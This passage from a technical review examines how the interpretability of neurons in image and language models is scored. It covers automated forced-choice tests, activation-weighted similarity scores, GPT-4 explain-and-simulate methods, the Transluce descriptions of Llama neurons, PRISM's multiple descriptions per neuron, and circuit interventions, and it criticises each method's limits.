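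This check supports the similarity measure more than the index. A curve detector's top images might show a clock, a plate and a car wheel, which share curves but little else, so the index could be low even though the neuron has one meaning. Klindt and colleagues preferred the index because the simulated test was often at its maximum and couldn't separate good neurons from very good ones. They then used the index to argue that directions found by a clustering method were more interpretable than the layer's 256 neurons. The human data covered only single neurons and none of those directions.

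### A forced-choice test without people

Zimmermann and colleagues automated the whole forced-choice test and used the result itself as the score. Their program measures similarity with DreamSim, a model that its developers tuned to match human judgements of which images look alike. For each test image, the program takes the average similarity to the strongly activating reference images and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is Δ₊ for the strong test image and Δ₋ for the weak one, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

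p = sigmoid(α(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

The score is the average of p over 20 pairs of test images. The constant α sets how quickly p approaches 1 as the difference grows. The team fitted only α to human answers, using 5% of the neurons that people had rated.

Across those 767 neurons, the program's scores and the human scores had a correlation of 0.80. Each human score comes from only about 30 answers, and the team estimates that the resulting noise would keep even a perfect measure from reaching a correlation above 0.82. The existing answers therefore can't show whether another program is better. Collecting four times as many answers per neuron would raise that limit to roughly 0.94 but require about 69,000 more answers.

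The team also made predictions before collecting any human data. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they picked the 42 untested neurons with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The highest-scoring neurons averaged 0.99 in both networks, while the lowest-scoring averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in ResNet-50. The 236 people who then took the test scored close to these predictions. The correlation was 0.85, though picking neurons from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to get than picking them at random.

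This is good evidence that the program can replace people in this test, but it shares the test's weaknesses, including the use of extreme test images. It may also score polysemantic neurons lower than people do. If about half of a neuron's reference images show cats and the rest show cars, a person can recognise a new cat from one good match, whereas the program averages over all nine images.

The team then scored more than 70 million neurons without human raters. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest, and networks that classified images more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of about −0.5). When a ResNet-50 was trained, its average jumped to around 0.93 in the first pass through the data and then declined. The team suspects that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that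 are harder to recognise. Even before training, the score was above chance, and the neurons' top images suggested that they depended heavily on colour. A neuron can therefore score highly because it is simple, even if the network has not learned a concept.

### Weighting every image by its activation

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also measures similarity between images, but uses a large set instead of a few top examples. It rescales a neuron's activations so that the lowest in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. The MonoSemanticity score is then the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the two images' rescaled activations.

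In the user study, 71 crowd workers compared 1,000 pairs of units. They saw the top 16 images for each unit and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three workers judged each pair, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but above 93% when they differed by 0.8 or more.

We can learn little about ordinary neurons from the study, because nearly all of them had the same score. In the image model CLIP, the best and worst neurons both scored about 0.01, while some autoencoder features scored close to 1. A pair of ordinary neurons would therefore always fall into the group where workers agreed with the score only slightly more often than chance. These "neurons" are also coordinates of the residual stream or of the final output, where no activation function is applied, so they are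 more like the neurons in the BERT study than like MLP neurons.

The weighting may be why the scores are so low. Suppose two units have the same top 16 images out of 10,000, all of koalas, with a rescaled activation of 1. The first unit has an activation of 0 on everything else, so its score depends only on how similar the koala images are. The second has an activation of 0.5 on everything else, which is plausible for a coordinate that takes both positive and negative values. Pairs of koala images then carry about 0.001% of the total weight, and the score is close to the average similarity of two arbitrary images. A worker who saw only the top 16 images couldn't tell the two units apart.

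The CLIP results fit this explanation. When the researchers measured similarity with another model, the average score of the ordinary coordinates changed from 0.01 to 0.48, again with almost no variation. Zimmermann and colleagues, whose score uses only images from the extremes of the activation range, found no systematic difference between a layer's own neurons and autoencoder features in an exploratory comparison. The two studies also used different networks, but whether autoencoders seem to help could depend on the measure.

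### Explaining and simulating

For language models, most automatic scores test a written description. In OpenAI's 2023 method, GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives only the description and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

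OpenAI applied this method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Just over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. This share is not comparable with the 35% that Anthropic's raters passed in ordinary models, because a low score may result from a poor description, as with CLIP-Dissect's names, or from a poor simulation based on a good one. OpenAI found that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's.

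Different mistakes can also produce the same score. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on 20 of 1,000 tokens, ten in passages about music and ten in passages about law, and the simulator follows each description perfectly.

| Description | Tokens predicted to fire | Correct predictions | Firings missed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music or law | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Music | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.70 |
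| Music, film or law | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.70 |

The first description scores 1.00, although the neuron is polysemantic. The second misses half of the firings, and the third predicts twice as many as there are. When firings are rare and equally strong, a description that makes no false predictions scores about the square root of the share of firings it covers. A score of 0.5 then means it covers a quarter of the firings, and the 80% in Anthropic's rule would correspond to a score of about 0.89.

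As in the forced-choice tests, an average score doesn't show how many neurons had high scores. To turn scores into a fraction of interpretable neurons, a researcher has to choose a cut-off, which requires human ratings of the same neurons.

In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, autoencoder features were clearer than neurons by both Claude's scores and the blinded rater's. This doesn't show that the two sets of scores agree on individual neurons, which would matter for estimating what fraction of neurons are interpretable.

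### Descriptions for every neuron in Llama

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the AI research lab Transluce published descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two numbers and can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so they described each direction separately. For example, one neuron had its most negative activations on passages about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive on text that mentioned the east, such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast".

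For each direction, a language model saw 10 to 20 top examples with the strongly activating tokens highlighted, and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A simulator scored the candidates on 20 other top examples and five random passages, and the team kept the best one. The random passages penalise descriptions that are too broad. Trying many candidates can make a large difference to the score. For one neuron, an early version of the method produced "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron would have looked uninterpretable if only the first description had been tried.

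The whole procedure cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. In related work, EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for language models, estimated that its method could explain 1.5 million autoencoder features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also reports that the explanations are similar to those people find.

Choi and colleagues compared their descriptions with human ones on 100 random neurons. Four experts first described several neurons. The one with consistently higher scores, a co-author, then described all 100 in six hours. This expert could see the simulator's score and revise a description, and wrote an average of three descriptions per neuron.

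| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions | Neurons on which the automatic description won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Larger model, not trained for it | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

In this comparison, a simulator scores descriptions written by a human expert and by a program. The expert had about three attempts per neuron and the program had 25. The team's results show that more attempts raise the score, so this probably explains some of the 0.06 gap. The simulator in the first row was trained on machine-written descriptions, and Choi and colleagues warn that it could learn associations between descriptions and activations that make no sense to people. The second row makes it less likely that such associations explain the program's whole advantage, because the program still scored higher with a simulator that had no such training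 (p = 0.02).

Changing the simulator lowered both averages by more than 0.2, although the neurons and descriptions were the same. The 0.61 therefore depends on the neurons, the descriptions and the simulator together, and is weak evidence about Llama's neurons alone. However, the human and automatic scores were correlated across neurons, so the same neurons seem to be hard for both people and programs to describe.

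Researchers could compare the simulator directly with human understanding by giving people the descriptions and having them predict the activations. This would be cheap for 100 neurons and would show whether a description that works for a simulator also works for a reader. It wouldn't solve the problem with the choice of examples, because most of the scored text again came from the top of the activation range.

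### Several descriptions for one neuron

A description of a neuron that responds to both music and law is incomplete unless it mentions both. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) therefore give every neuron five descriptions in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*. Their program, PRISM, samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group.

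PRISM then measures how similar the five descriptions are. A neuron that responds only to expressions of time should get five descriptions that all mention time, while a polysemantic neuron should get a mixture. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic, but PRISM's descriptions of it ranged from quantities to indefinite articles. The fixed number of descriptions is a limitation, since a neuron with eight meanings still gets only five.

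To test a description, a language model writes ten passages that fit it. The score is the probability that one of these passages activates the neuron more than a random passage does, so a worthless description scores about 0.5.

| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, one per neuron | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 |

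The earlier methods differ between the columns. Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of the five descriptions, but the average one was no better than a single description from an earlier method. Some of the gain is luck, because with only ten passages per description, even five worthless descriptions would have an expected best score of about 0.61 if their scores varied independently. The 0.85 is well above this, so PRISM probably did find real patterns in many GPT-2 XL neurons. The evidence is weaker for Llama.

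In a small check against human judgment, seven participants labelled PRISM's groups for eight neurons and features, then rated from 0 to 1 how much the labels had in common. Their ratings broadly matched PRISM's. For one polysemantic neuron, a participant gave 0.40 and PRISM gave 0.38. However, the participants worked with groups that PRISM had already made, so if it had split one pattern into five or mixed two patterns together, they would have started from the same mistake.

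### Neurons that matter for an answer

None of these measures tests whether a neuron's supposed meaning affects what the model does. Huang and colleagues tested this for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons by intervening on the neurons. They found that even the neurons with the most confident descriptions had little or no causal effect of the kind the descriptions implied.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) first looked for neurons that matter for a particular answer and only then read their descriptions. Such a set of neurons, with the connections between them, is called a circuit. In one task, the model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "the athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with "athlete". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice, kept the top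 ones, and set all the others to their average activations. If the model still favors the right verb as strongly as before, the circuit is sufficient. They also set only the circuit's neurons to their averages, to check that the model no longer favored the right verb.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, with a neuron counted separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons, partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, where no activation function singles out particular coordinates. Circuits made from the output coordinates were about 100 times as large. A better method for estimating influence closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

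A small circuit doesn't have to consist of interpretable neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to Texas, cooking terms and Korean text. Only Texas is relevant to a question about Dallas, so the neuron can play a clear role in the answer even if every human rater finds it uninterpretable. The number of neurons in a circuit measures how concentrated the computation is on a given input, whereas raters judge what a neuron does across many inputs.

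A second experiment used the Transluce descriptions and asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These 23 neurons fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Strengthening, weakening or reversing the activations in a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

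The interventions are better evidence about the 23 neurons than plausible names alone, because they had the effects that the names suggested. They are much weaker evidence about neurons in general. The 23 are 9% of the circuit, and the researchers chose them because their descriptions made sense. The 9% is also not an estimate of the interpretable share, since some of the other 234 may have clear meanings that weren't useful for the story. Steering equally influential neurons with unhelpful descriptions would show how much the descriptions add.

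The circuit results therefore mostly do not address the low human ratings. The results are a good reason to keep studying neurons, and they weaken the argument that researchers need autoencoders to find small circuits. But people still have to understand the neurons in a circuit, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better descriptions of neurons and better ways to group them.

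Bricken and colleagues suggest a test that would combine the two kinds of evidence by replacing a model's activations with those that a simulator predicts from the descriptions. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices. At the same prices, the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would cost $32 to $64 for a text of that length, and less for the question, which is far shorter. If the model still answered "Austin", the descriptions would have captured what the answer depends on in those neurons.
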